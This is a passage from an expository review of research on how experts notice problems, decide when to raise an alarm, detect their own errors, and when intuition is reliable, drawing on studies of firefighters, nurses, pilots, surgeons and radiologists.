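They conclude that risk assessment is largely a matter of recognising patterns, not merely of weighing risks against benefits. The commanders' accounts give this some support. One said he had perhaps five or six templates in his head and that most incidents fitted one of them. But the table cannot show whether commanders were recognising patterns or weighing risks, because they might adapt a procedure by doing either. The commander who chose the smaller hose seems to have done at least some weighing. The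 percentages do not describe ordinary fires, because the participants chose incidents that had tested them. Since all the participants were experienced, the percentages also cannot show how experts differ from beginners.

### A rule for when to raise the alarm

Decision theory offers a standard to compare these judgments with. Let *p* be the probability that a problem is real. Raising the alarm is a waste if there is no problem, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent does harm if there is a problem, so its expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm that an alarm would have prevented. A person should therefore raise the alarm when

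*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the problem is real. The right side gets smaller as missing the problem becomes more harmful.

In one imaginary case, a nurse thinks there is a 2% chance that a baby has a serious infection. In another, a technician thinks there is a 40% chance that an indicator light on a spare monitor is about to fail. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, and a false alarm does the same harm in both cases.

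| | Serious infection | Trivial fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is real | 2% | 40% |
| Odds | 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a miss | 200 | 0.5 |
| Odds needed to justify an alarm | 0.005 | 2 |
| Expected cost of raising the alarm | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Expected cost of staying silent | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Better choice | Raise the alarm | Stay silent |

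The nurse should speak up even though she is probably wrong. The fault is 20 times as likely as the infection, but the technician should still leave the light alone. The nurse does not need the exact figure of 200 for the harm of a miss, because at a 2% chance of infection she should raise the alarm as long as a miss is more than 49 times as harmful as a false alarm.

If the nurse always calls a doctor at a 2% chance of infection, about 49 of every 50 of those calls will be false alarms. That is the right policy given the harm of a missed infection and of a needless call, but false alarms may do more harm if the doctor gets tired of them and stops coming quickly. Each one then makes the next real alarm less useful, and the nurse should take that into account when deciding whether to call.

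People may also disagree about how much false alarms and misses matter. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that power companies fear false alarms from automatic monitoring equipment far more than missed ones, because false alarms cost them revenue. They may therefore set the threshold so high that the equipment becomes insensitive. A company could apply the rule correctly, given how it weighs the two errors, and still choose a threshold that people living near the plant would reject.

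The simple rule leaves out the option to wait and look again, which the firefighters and surgeons relied on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fire will turn towards a crew, and that leaving unnecessarily counts as a loss of 1 and being trapped as a loss of 100. The odds of 0.11 exceed the loss ratio of 0.01, so under the simple rule the crew should leave now, with an expected loss of 0.9.

But suppose the crew will know within ten minutes which way the fire is going. Waiting does harm only if the fire turns and closes the escape route before they leave. If a fire that turned would have a 5% chance of closing the route in that time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.10 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5, and the crew should wait. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 2 and they should leave. The fire has a 10% chance of turning in both cases, so the decision depends on how long the route stays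 open. Being trapped is actually far more than 100 times as bad as an unnecessary walk, so in practice the crew should wait only if the route is almost certain to stay open.

The other severity cues also fit into this calculation. Delay does more harm when the margin is small, the decline is fast, or the next step is irreversible. Missing a deviation does more harm when it could affect other things. Experts who attend to these cues are considering the calculation's inputs, whether or not they do the calculation.

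### Do experts follow the rule?

Experts rarely describe making this kind of calculation. The nurse who saw the mottled baby told the doctor that they were "in big trouble", which expressed both what she thought was happening and how much it mattered. In the recognition-primed decision model, recognising a situation also brings its goals to mind. If so, some sense of severity would come with the recognition, and the nurse would not need a separate step to work out how bad a possible infection would be.

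Some evidence suggests that bodily reactions to risk can come before conscious judgment. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that people in a gambling experiment showed physical signs of anxiety about risky choices before they knew the choices were risky. People with a certain kind of brain damage lacked these reactions and were much less able to detect and respond to the risk. But a gambling task is very different from work on a hospital ward, and an anxious reaction might reflect the likelihood of a loss, its size, or both.

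Other evidence suggests that experts weigh how much a deviation matters. The commanders whom Taynor and colleagues studied relied mainly on recognition for decisions about fighting the fire, but they mostly compared several options for decisions about organisation and negotiation, which made up 28% of the total. They used recognition more where they had the most expertise. However, these findings describe how the commanders chose actions, and judging severity is only one part of that choice.

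The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. The rule specifies the best choice but not how a person should reach it. A nurse who has seen many babies, and has learned which missed signs led to disaster, might react strongly to mottled skin and weakly to a slightly fast pulse. Her reactions could match the rule closely even if she never thinks about odds or consequences. They would also be fast, which is useful on a busy ward. The likely weakness is that such reactions may be slow to change when the consequences of errors change. Surgeons who learned when open surgery was routine may still feel that converting to it is the safe choice, even if they have hardly done any open operations for years.

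A study could test this by having experienced nurses assess the same simulated babies in two situations, one where a doctor is free and standing nearby, and one where the doctor would have to leave another sick patient, so a false alarm could do more harm. If nurses weigh that harm, they should call the doctor less often for borderline babies when the doctor is busy. If their sense of severity depends only on what the baby looks like, they should call about equally often. Fewer calls still wouldn't show whether the nurses had reasoned about the harm or had simply learned to recognise a busy doctor as part of the situation.

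Such an experiment would need to separate sensitivity from the criterion, which interviews do not distinguish. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person can tell real problems from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before responding. *Fault diagnosis with multi-state alarms in a nuclear power control simulator* describes an experiment that used both measures to compare two-state and three-state alarms. A third state lets a display show uncertainty. Su and Yurcik cite evidence that displays with levels such as danger, uncertain and safe lead to fewer misses and fewer false alarms than those with only danger and safe.

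If the rule is right, the criterion should move when the costs change, even if sensitivity stays the same. Interviews about past incidents cannot test this because they contain no probability estimates made before the outcome was known. The surgical study would be a good place to start. Researchers could show surgeons many recorded operations, stop each one before the decision, and ask how likely an injury would be if they continued and whether they would convert. If two surgeons gave the same probability but made different choices, they would disagree about the costs or about how much risk to accept. If they gave different probabilities, researchers could use the recordings to check whose estimates were closer to what happened.

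## How do experts catch their own mistakes, and which do they leave alone?

Experts cause some of the deviations they have to notice and judge. Psychologists usually follow James Reason in dividing these errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) gives an example of each from airline flying.

A captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet meant to enter 8,000 in the altitude window, but entered 3,000. This was a slip, because the intention was right but the action did not match it. Another captain meant to level off at 10,000 feet but forgot after the first officer distracted him. This was a lapse. A third captain waited for automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to soften the landing. He did not realise that the system skips them when an aircraft descends too fast, and he landed very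 hard. This was a mistake, because he carried out his plan but the plan was wrong.

To detect an error, people have to compare what they did with something else. The captain who entered 3,000 could have compared the number with what he meant to enter. Comparing his actions with his intentions would only have reassured the captain who waited for the callouts, because he was doing exactly what he intended.

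### The routes to detection

Much of the work on how people detect their own errors builds on experiments by Carl Martin Allwood and a diary study by Abigail Sellen. Together with Reason's work, these suggest five routes:

| Route | What the person compares | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action feels wrong | The action with the intention | Slips, sometimes before they are complete | Mistakes |
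| The outcome is unexpected | The result with the expected result | Slips and mistakes with visible effects | Errors with a plausible result or a late one |
| A routine check | The present state with the required state | Lapses | Mistakes about what the required state is |
| The world blocks the action | Nothing, because the action cannot continue | Impossible actions, such as using the wrong key | Wrong actions that are possible |
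| Another person steps in | The action or result with what that person knows | Mistakes | Slips, if the other person does not know the intention |

Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day and how they noticed it. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) draws its categories from nearly 600 of these errors. By Alexander's figures for the diary study, people noticed 39.5% of their errors from the outcome, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% because something blocked them. Another person had to intervene in 15.6% of cases. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people usually discovered them when something reminded them of what they had meant to do.

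People can only record errors they eventually noticed, so the diaries show how people found errors but not how many they missed. The diaries also describe everyday life, where many outcomes are immediately visible.

People also look for errors they know they tend to make. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, give the example of writing last year's date in January. Someone who knows about this habit can check the date even though nothing about it looks odd.

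### How many errors people catch

Laboratory experiments can count the errors people miss, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In 1984, Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. According to Alexander, the participants detected 69% of their errors overall, but 87% of errors in carrying out a step and only 52% of errors in choosing a method.

They also caught the two kinds of error in different ways. They suddenly saw what they had done wrong in 64% of the execution errors but only 23% of the method errors. For another 26% of the method errors, they noticed that a result looked strange before they knew why, like the captain who sensed that something was wrong in the house fire.

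People can catch an error this way only if it produces a strange result. In an earlier experiment, *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982) found that people detected 25 of 56 errors, most often because a calculation gave an extreme value. A student who calculates an average height of 17 metres will look for the error, but one who gets 1.7 metres instead of 1.6 probably won't. Telling some participants to check each step after completing it eliminated only nine errors.

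Antonio Rizzo and colleagues used Allwood's categories in a 1987 experiment in which 16 people searched a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 of them (86%). The researchers divided mistakes into those where people applied a familiar rule wrongly and those where they had to work out something new. Alexander gives the results for two versions of the task:

| How people detected the error | Slips and lapses | Familiar rule applied wrongly | Working out something new |
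|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | | | |
| Suddenly saw the error | 72% | 42% | 15% |
| Noticed something odd | 4% | 35% | 57% |
| Found it in a routine check | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Did not detect it | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| **Second version** | | | |
| Suddenly saw the error | 82% | 82% | 29% |
| Noticed something odd | 4% | 10% | 37% |
| Found it in a routine check | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Did not detect it | 5% | 6% | 32% |

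In the second version, people missed about a third of the errors they made while working out something new but only 5% of slips and lapses, as we would expect if mistakes are harder to detect. In the first version, however, they missed similar shares of all three. They rarely saw the errors made while working out something new directly, but odd results alerted them to most of these errors. So people can detect mistakes, but they depend much more on informative results to find them.

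Zapf et al. (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, found that computer users detected 96.5% of their errors at work, a higher rate than in two word-processing experiments. People may well be better at checking their own familiar work. The workplace rate could also be too high, because an observer in an office has no record of the correct answers and could miss a wrong figure in a document for the same reason as the person who typed it.

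Lapses are hard to detect because the person has done nothing that could feel wrong, and often there is no odd result to notice. People usually detect a lapse only when they notice that an expected event hasn't happened or when they later remember what they intended to do. Even then, they may not remember whether they did it. Blavier and colleagues report that people tend to check the result rather than search their memory, for instance by finding out whether there is sugar in the coffee. This doesn't work when the result can't be seen, as when a nurse needs to know whether a patient had a tablet ten minutes ago.

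### Two layers of monitoring in typists

A typist who presses the wrong key can detect the error from the feel of the keystroke or from the word on the screen. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated these two sources in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). As skilled typists typed words, a program corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The researchers recorded whether the typists thought they had made an error and whether they slowed down, as people tend to do after an error.

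| What the fingers typed | What the screen showed | What typists tended to report | Did they slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No error | No |
| Error | Error | An error | Yes |
| Error | Correct word | No error | Yes |
| Correct word | Error | An error | No |

The typists based their reports on what appeared on the screen, but their typing speed depended on what they had actually typed. They took the blame for errors the program had inserted and the credit for its corrections. In a further experiment, Logan and Crump told typists that the program might alter their words, but the typists still tended to take credit for the corrections.

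Logan and Crump concluded that an inner process monitors keystrokes and an outer one monitors the resulting words. If so, people can be wrong when they report on an error, even though their behaviour shows that some part of the system registered it. Researchers therefore learn more by measuring both reports and behaviour. They can insert errors into a language model's output, much as Logan and Crump inserted errors into the text typists saw on screen.

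The slowing could also come from a momentary loss of coordination, which might produce the wrong keystroke and delay the next one without any process detecting the error. Stafford (2014) describes a typing study that set out to separate such lapses from error detection. Stafford also notes that typing suits this research because typists press backspace all the time, whereas most experiments ask people to signal an error with an unfamiliar response, which may itself slow them down.

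Neither process would help a typist who believes that "seperate" is correct, because her fingers would type what she intended and the screen would show the word she expected.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also suggest more than one process. In simple tasks that require a quick choice between responses, a wave called the error-related negativity appears after errors. Researchers first took it for a sign of error detection, but Blavier and colleagues cite later studies that also found it after some correct responses and after errors that people started but corrected in time. It may therefore reflect general control over the action. A later wave, the error positivity, appeared only after people completed an error, so it is a better candidate for a sign of detection. These experiments involve slips in tasks lasting about a second and reveal little about how people discover that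 a plan is wrong.

### Who catches errors on airliners

Alexander studied 245 reports of pilot errors on commercial passenger flights, all from a confidential US reporting system. For 224 of them she gives a breakdown of who caught the error:

| Who detected the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 54 | 24% |
| The other crew member | 42 | 19% |
| Air traffic control | 118 | 53% |
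| Other ground staff | 10 | 4% |

She expected pilots to catch slips more easily than lapses or mistakes, but found no significant difference. Pilots caught 14% of their own slips, 26% of their own lapses and 19% of their own mistakes.

This does not contradict the laboratory results. Pilots rarely report a slip that they correct within a second, so the slips in the database are mostly those that pilots failed to catch quickly. Intentions are also unusually public in aviation. A controller knows which altitude the crew should be flying at and can see their actual altitude, so the controller can detect a slip almost as easily as a misunderstanding.

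The reports also suggest why routine checks are worthwhile, even though such checks caught few errors in the laboratory. Routine checks caught 47% of the lapses that the crew themselves found. Inattention contributed to 89% of all lapses, and interruptions contributed to 20 lapses but no slips. A crew member who has lost track of an intention may have no reason to be suspicious, so it helps to have a check that happens whether or not anyone suspects an error.

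Incident reports leave out errors that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) describes the Line Operations Safety Audit, which records some of these errors. Expert observers accompany crews on normal flights and code the crews' errors and how they respond to them. Crews face no penalty for what the observers see. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain that the audits grew out of the view that errors happen every day and that what matters is how crews manage them.

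In the group's early audits, crews did not respond to roughly half of the errors that observers recorded, and most errors had no consequences. This is good evidence that flights usually stay safe despite many uncorrected errors. But more than half of the recorded errors were deliberate departures from procedure, which Alexander had excluded from her own study because nobody needs help to detect them. The overall figures therefore don't measure how well pilots detect their unintended errors.

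### Why an outsider catches different errors

Someone performing an action knows what they intended to do, which an observer usually doesn't. If someone makes tea after deciding to make coffee, only that person is likely to know that anything went wrong. When the intention itself is wrong, an observer has the advantage, because they may not share the understanding of the situation that led to it.

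David Woods found in 1984 that plant operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but that it took someone new to the situation to detect their errors of diagnosis. Blavier and colleagues connect this with fixation. They also cite a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, in which outside observers detected only about 30% of errors. The observers did better if they were experts, if they watched the error as it happened, and if the error was a mistake rather than a slip.

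An outsider may lose this advantage if they first hear what the person in charge thinks is happening. In the sepsis case, the experienced nurse saw the baby's skin before the trainee told her the baby seemed sleepy. If she had heard that first, she might have looked at him differently.

Two people can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two pilots mishears one clearance in 100. If their errors are independent, both will mishear the same clearance only once in 10,000. But if half of each pilot's errors come from radio interference that affects both, they will both be wrong about once in 200, so even an attentive second pilot is a much weaker check.

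### Errors that experts leave alone

Laurence Wioland and René Amalberti argued in *When Errors Serve Safety* (1996) that experts detect many of their errors but leave the ones that seem harmless, saving their attention for keeping the situation under control. In Amalberti's account, people balance what they need to control against the risk of exhausting their mental resources. Reason's chapter *The detection of errors* (1990) similarly describes errors as the "inevitable and usually acceptable price" of coping quickly with difficult tasks.

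Correcting an error takes time and attention, and can introduce a new one. A doctor who misspells a word in her notes while a patient is getting worse should probably carry on without fixing it. She can judge this only if she has some sense of how serious the error is.

Staff at a French medical emergency centre seemed to apply a similar standard to other people's errors. Researchers showed experienced physicians and call handlers simulated episodes from their own centre and asked them to comment. The participants concentrated on errors that could affect how safely the centre ran, and did not pick up every error. This fits Wioland and Amalberti's argument, but participants who said nothing about an error may have missed it.

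The same doubt applies to a 1962 study of hospital medication that Alexander describes. An observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses, who reported none of them. The researchers estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports, and concluded that the nurses had not noticed their mistakes. They were probably right about many of the omitted doses and wrong drugs. But they also counted a dose as an error if it was half an hour late, and a busy nurse could know that a dose was late and consider it unimportant.

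In contrast, *Recovery at the edge of error* found that both senior physicians and residents made errors in critical care, but the experts corrected theirs as soon as they detected them. The two findings are compatible if few errors in critical care are clearly harmless, or if most are easy to correct. Still, they suggest that leaving errors alone is not a general habit of experts.

People can also tolerate too much. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airline audits found that flights with more deliberate rule-breaking also had more mismanaged errors and more undesired aircraft states, such as the wrong speed or altitude. On average, these flights faced about as many outside threats, such as bad weather, as other flights did, so harder flights are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Less careful crews may both break more rules and mismanage more errors. But a crew that often skips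 a step without harm may also lose the check that would have caught a later error.

### Slowing down when you should

Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues studied how surgeons switch from largely automatic work to more deliberate attention when they should not rely on routine. The researchers called this "slowing down when you should". They interviewed 28 surgeons and observed operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts.

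Surgeons shifted out of routine mode in several ways, not always by slowing their hands. Some stopped to reassess or ask a colleague. Others removed distractions, for example by ending a conversation, or kept operating but concentrated harder. The smallest changes were brief adjustments that an observer could easily overlook. The researchers also described "drifting", in which surgeons stayed in routine mode when the situation called for more attention.

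Some of these changes were responses to something unexpected, such as unusual bleeding or unclear anatomy. Surgeons planned others before the operation because they knew a particular step was risky. The distinction matters for mistakes because a surgeon who has misidentified a duct may feel no conflict between intention and action, and may see nothing odd until after the cut. A planned pause before cutting does not depend on her already being suspicious.

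These studies show that surgeons recognise and use such pauses, but they did not measure how many injuries the pauses prevented. A surgeon who pauses only to look at the same structure from the same angle may just become more confident in a mistake. Showing the structure to a colleague or exposing more of the anatomy gives her new information to check her judgement against.

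## How accurate is expert noticing, and when does it fail?

Interviews about past incidents cannot show how often experts are right. To measure this, researchers must record experts' suspicions before anyone knows the outcome, in routine cases as well as memorable ones. Most of the good studies come from medicine, where doctors and nurses see many similar patients and hospital records show what happened to them.

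### Doctors who feel that something is wrong

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 visits by children with a recent illness to family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination, and any gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the reason was unclear. A panel that did not know these answers later identified 21 children who had gone into hospital with a serious infection.

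In 3,369 cases the illness had not seemed serious to the doctor, so a gut feeling was the only warning:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had none | 4 | 3,319 |

The likelihood ratio compares how common the feeling was in the two groups of children. Doctors had the feeling for 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection and for 44 of the 3,363 others, so the ratio is (2/6) / (44/3,363), or about 25.5, which is very high for a medical sign.

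Multiplying a child's odds of serious infection before the feeling by the ratio gives the odds after it. The feeling raised the odds from 6/3,363, or about 0.0018, to about 0.045. The chance of a serious infection therefore rose from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 23, and 22 of every 23 alarms were false. Even a strong signal is usually wrong when the problem is this rare. If one child in five had been seriously ill to begin with, the same ratio would have raised the chance from 20% to about 86%.

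By the decision rule for raising an alarm, acting at odds of 0.045 is still worthwhile if a missed infection does more than 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet if acting means examining the child again or asking a colleague, which is roughly what Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend. They are more cautious about sending every such child to hospital, at least when the doctor is inexperienced.

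The absence of a gut feeling was not very reassuring, since doctors had none for four of the six sick children. The ratio also rests on very few cases. If doctors had had a gut feeling about only one of the sick children instead of two, it would have been about 13. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

Doctors were far more likely to have the feeling when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones. Parents know what is normal for their child, so the doctors were partly relying on the parents' expectations. Doctors were also more likely to have the feeling when the child was drowsy, was breathing differently or did not laugh.

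Some doctors felt that something was wrong but still did not refer the child. Of the 21 children who ended up in hospital, nine were not referred at the first visit, and the doctor had this feeling in four of those cases. One of these doctors thought a one-year-old was having an asthma attack, but the child had pneumonia.

### A larger study with a less encouraging result

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed 8,394 children in England with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling in 20% of cases, compared with about 3% in Flanders. When they had a gut feeling, they prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after adjustment for other factors, the feeling did not predict whether a child would get worse or go into hospital within 30 days.

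The English and Flemish results probably differ partly because the clinicians were reporting different things. The strongest predictor of a gut feeling in England was a crackling sound in the chest, which is an ordinary examination finding. If the feeling mostly reflects such findings, it will add little to an analysis that already includes them. The Flemish result comes from children whose examination had been reassuring, so the feeling could add more. Treatment could also have hidden some of the feeling's value, since a child who gets antibiotics because the doctor is worried may then avoid hospital. Still, the English result is a good reason not to assume the figure of 25.5 applies to doctors' intuition in general.

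Other studies also give mixed results. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, doctors' alarm about feverish children was of limited use, especially among trainees, but a sense of reassurance did predict that a child had no serious bacterial infection. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* combined earlier studies and found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when a doctor had a gut feeling about the patient. Such feelings were uncommon when patients had no symptoms.

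### Nurses' worry

Hospital nurses watch the same patients for hours, so they have more chance to notice a change. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four units at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital, to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. The nurses did this at the start of every shift and again whenever their worry changed. A score of 2 or more meant that they thought the patient was deteriorating. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts and checked which patients moved to intensive care within 24 hours:

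| Nurse's score | Likelihood ratio | Risk of transfer per patient-day |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | – | 0.15% |
| 3 or 4 | 17.8 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 40.4 | 5.8% |

Discrimination was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores. This is higher than for most published early warning scores, which hospitals calculate from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure.

Even at the highest level of worry, about 94% of patients did not go to intensive care the next day. Many patients get worse and then recover on the ward, so the nurses could still have been right about them. Reviewers who did not know the scores looked at 492 events that nurses had flagged and judged 380 of them (77%) to be real deterioration. They confirmed 68% of the events flagged by nurses in their first year and 79% of those flagged by the rest.

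The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower than these figures. When a worried nurse calls a doctor, the call itself can lead to the transfer that counts as a correct prediction. The reviewers also examined only events that a nurse had flagged, so they did not record a miss when a patient deteriorated unnoticed and recovered without an emergency call.

The study cannot show how much of the worry came from recognising a pattern and how much from reading the charts. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review, reports that nurses often describe worry before the vital signs change, but all the evidence it found was retrospective. Nurses may also mean different things by "worry". In the Mayo study, when a second, senior nurse scored the same patient, the two gave the same score 70% of the time.

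### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists can sense that a mammogram is abnormal after seeing it for half a second. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on several kinds of image, including mammograms that had been reported as normal but came from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists did better than chance even when these mammograms showed no visible sign of cancer.

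This is a clear case of detection without identification, since there is no lump for the radiologist to point to. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes two possible sources of the signal. In some images, a quick impression may guide the eyes to a particular spot. In others, the signal may come from the overall texture of the breast, which would explain why radiologists can also detect it in the healthy breast of a woman whose other breast has cancer.

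The skill comes from training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people with no training performed at chance, even with unlimited time. Radiologists did about as well with a glimpse as with a longer look.

But the impressions are not very consistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw the same images on two occasions. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, only 13 reached 0.6, the usual minimum, and none reached 0.75. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31.

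Averaging would help with this. If *r* is the reliability of one reader, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* readers as

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the radiologists' errors are unrelated, averaging ten radiologists' judgments would raise consistency from *r* = 0.31 to about 0.82. The average would still contain any mistake that all ten tend to make.

### Missing what is in plain view

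In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not see it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Researchers have since adapted the test for language models.

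Doctors also miss things that matter more than a gorilla in a lung scan, which a radiologist can overlook and still do the job of finding nodules. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15 cm piece of catheter that stayed in a patient for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to see it on scans. It also cites a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for found at least one in 55.5 patients on average, so most patients had a lesion that was visible to someone who knew what to look for.

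Hults and colleagues define inattentional blindness strictly, as missing something fully visible and completely unexpected while attending to something else. A radiologist who misses a second tumour after finding the first has made a different error, because radiologists know that tumours can occur together. Most of the 14 papers they reviewed did not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors. The cause affects the remedy, because people can practise dividing their attention among things they expect, but practice may not help with things they do not expect at all.

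It is unclear whether expertise helps people notice unexpected objects. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think the analysts were better at filtering out what did not matter for the comparison. But in a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues cite, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Unlike the gorilla, the gun was relevant to the experts' work. Expertise may help people notice more within their field and cause them to notice less outside it, although two studies are not enough to establish this.

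Employers probably cannot solve the problem by hiring more attentive people, because scores on tests of memory and attention poorly predict who will notice something unexpected. Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by someone with different expectations or a different task, for whom the object would not be a surprise.

### Holding on to a mistaken explanation

People can also see the evidence and explain it away. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied this kind of fixation in real and simulated emergencies at nuclear plants, steel mills and similar sites. The operators usually began with an explanation that was correct, or at least plausible on the early evidence, but did not revise it when the situation changed.

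De Keyser and Woods described several forms of fixation. Some operators stuck to one explanation and kept repeating the same action. Others moved quickly between explanations but never considered the right one. Someone who checks only whether operators are willing to change their minds would miss this second form. A third group kept believing that nothing was seriously wrong as the signs of trouble mounted.

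One might expect experts to fixate more, because they know more ways to explain an awkward finding. Paul Feltovich and colleagues saw heart specialists explain such findings this way in difficult cases, and in 2001 they called the explanations "knowledge shields". For example, a specialist might attribute a missing sign to an unusual form of the suspected disease. Such an explanation is sometimes correct, which makes the habit hard to give up.

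However, in an earlier experiment, reported in *LCS*, Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues gave four real cases of childhood heart disease to four medical students, four trainees and four experts. Some cases were "garden paths", with strong early signs of the wrong disease and contrary evidence later in the file. In one, the heart sounds were typical of a common condition, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, but the child had a rarer one in which the veins from the lungs connect to the wrong place. The recurrent errors the researchers identified came from the less experienced participants.

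The researchers suspected that beginners have vague expectations about each disease. A student who does not know exactly what a hole in the heart should look like on an X-ray will not notice when the X-ray does not fit that diagnosis. So beginners may hold on to a wrong diagnosis because they miss the contradiction, while experts may hold on to the same one because they see the contradiction but have a ready explanation for it. The study had only 12 participants, so this is only a plausible reading.

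### What a team adds and what it costs

A newcomer can catch a wrong diagnosis that the operators have missed, which is one argument for teams. Klein (2006) gives others in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*. A team can watch more cues than one person, bring more kinds of expertise, and work on several things at once. However, Klein concludes that teams are not necessarily better at detecting problems, because they also face barriers that can make them less alert, hide early signs, or confuse their interpretation of the first data.

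Some of the trade-off follows from arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five team members independently notices a real problem 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal shifts.

| When the team responds | Real problems caught | Normal shifts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone is worried | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of the five is worried | 99% | 23% |
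| At least two of the five are worried | 91% | 2% |

A team that acts only when two members are worried does better than a lone observer on both counts. But this works only if members mention suspicions they would not act on alone. If everyone waits to be sure, the team never learns that two members were uneasy. A problem that developed slowly can then look like a sudden emergency, because whoever saw the early signs did not mention them. The advantage also shrinks if the members share the same information or the same mistaken explanation.

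Even when someone voices a suspicion, others may do little about it. When nurses in the Mayo study raised a patient's score to 4 during a shift, they called a doctor or other clinician 98% of the time, but the clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. In some of the other cases, the clinician may have dealt with the problem by phone. Still, a hospital that wants to benefit from nurses' worry has to consider how clinicians respond to the call as well as how accurate the worry is.

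### When to trust an intuition

Gary Klein had spent his career studying successful experts, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of judgment. They set out to map their disagreements, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most of the important issues.

Kahneman's heuristics and biases tradition has strong evidence for its scepticism. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had. Lewis Goldberg later built formulas to imitate each of 29 clinicians who were diagnosing patients from personality tests. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.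 A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, but people do not, as the radiologists' two sets of impressions also showed.

In the naturalistic research, the neonatal nurses could often tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests detected it. Interviewers got them to describe cues that were not yet in the medical literature, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers used them to train new staff. A formula can weigh such cues well, but only after someone has discovered them.

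The two traditions also judge professionals by different standards. Naturalistic researchers compare them with the best people in their field, while heuristics-and-biases researchers compare them with the best possible use of the data. An experienced clinician can be better than a novice but worse than a formula, so both groups may be describing the same person correctly.

Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition has two conditions: an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and enough practice and feedback for the person to learn them. Burning buildings and sick babies usually give some sign of what is coming, but stock prices give none to someone using public information, because traders would already have acted on it. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail the first condition too, since experts in one 15-year study did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

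Feedback can also lead experts to trust a faulty intuition. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

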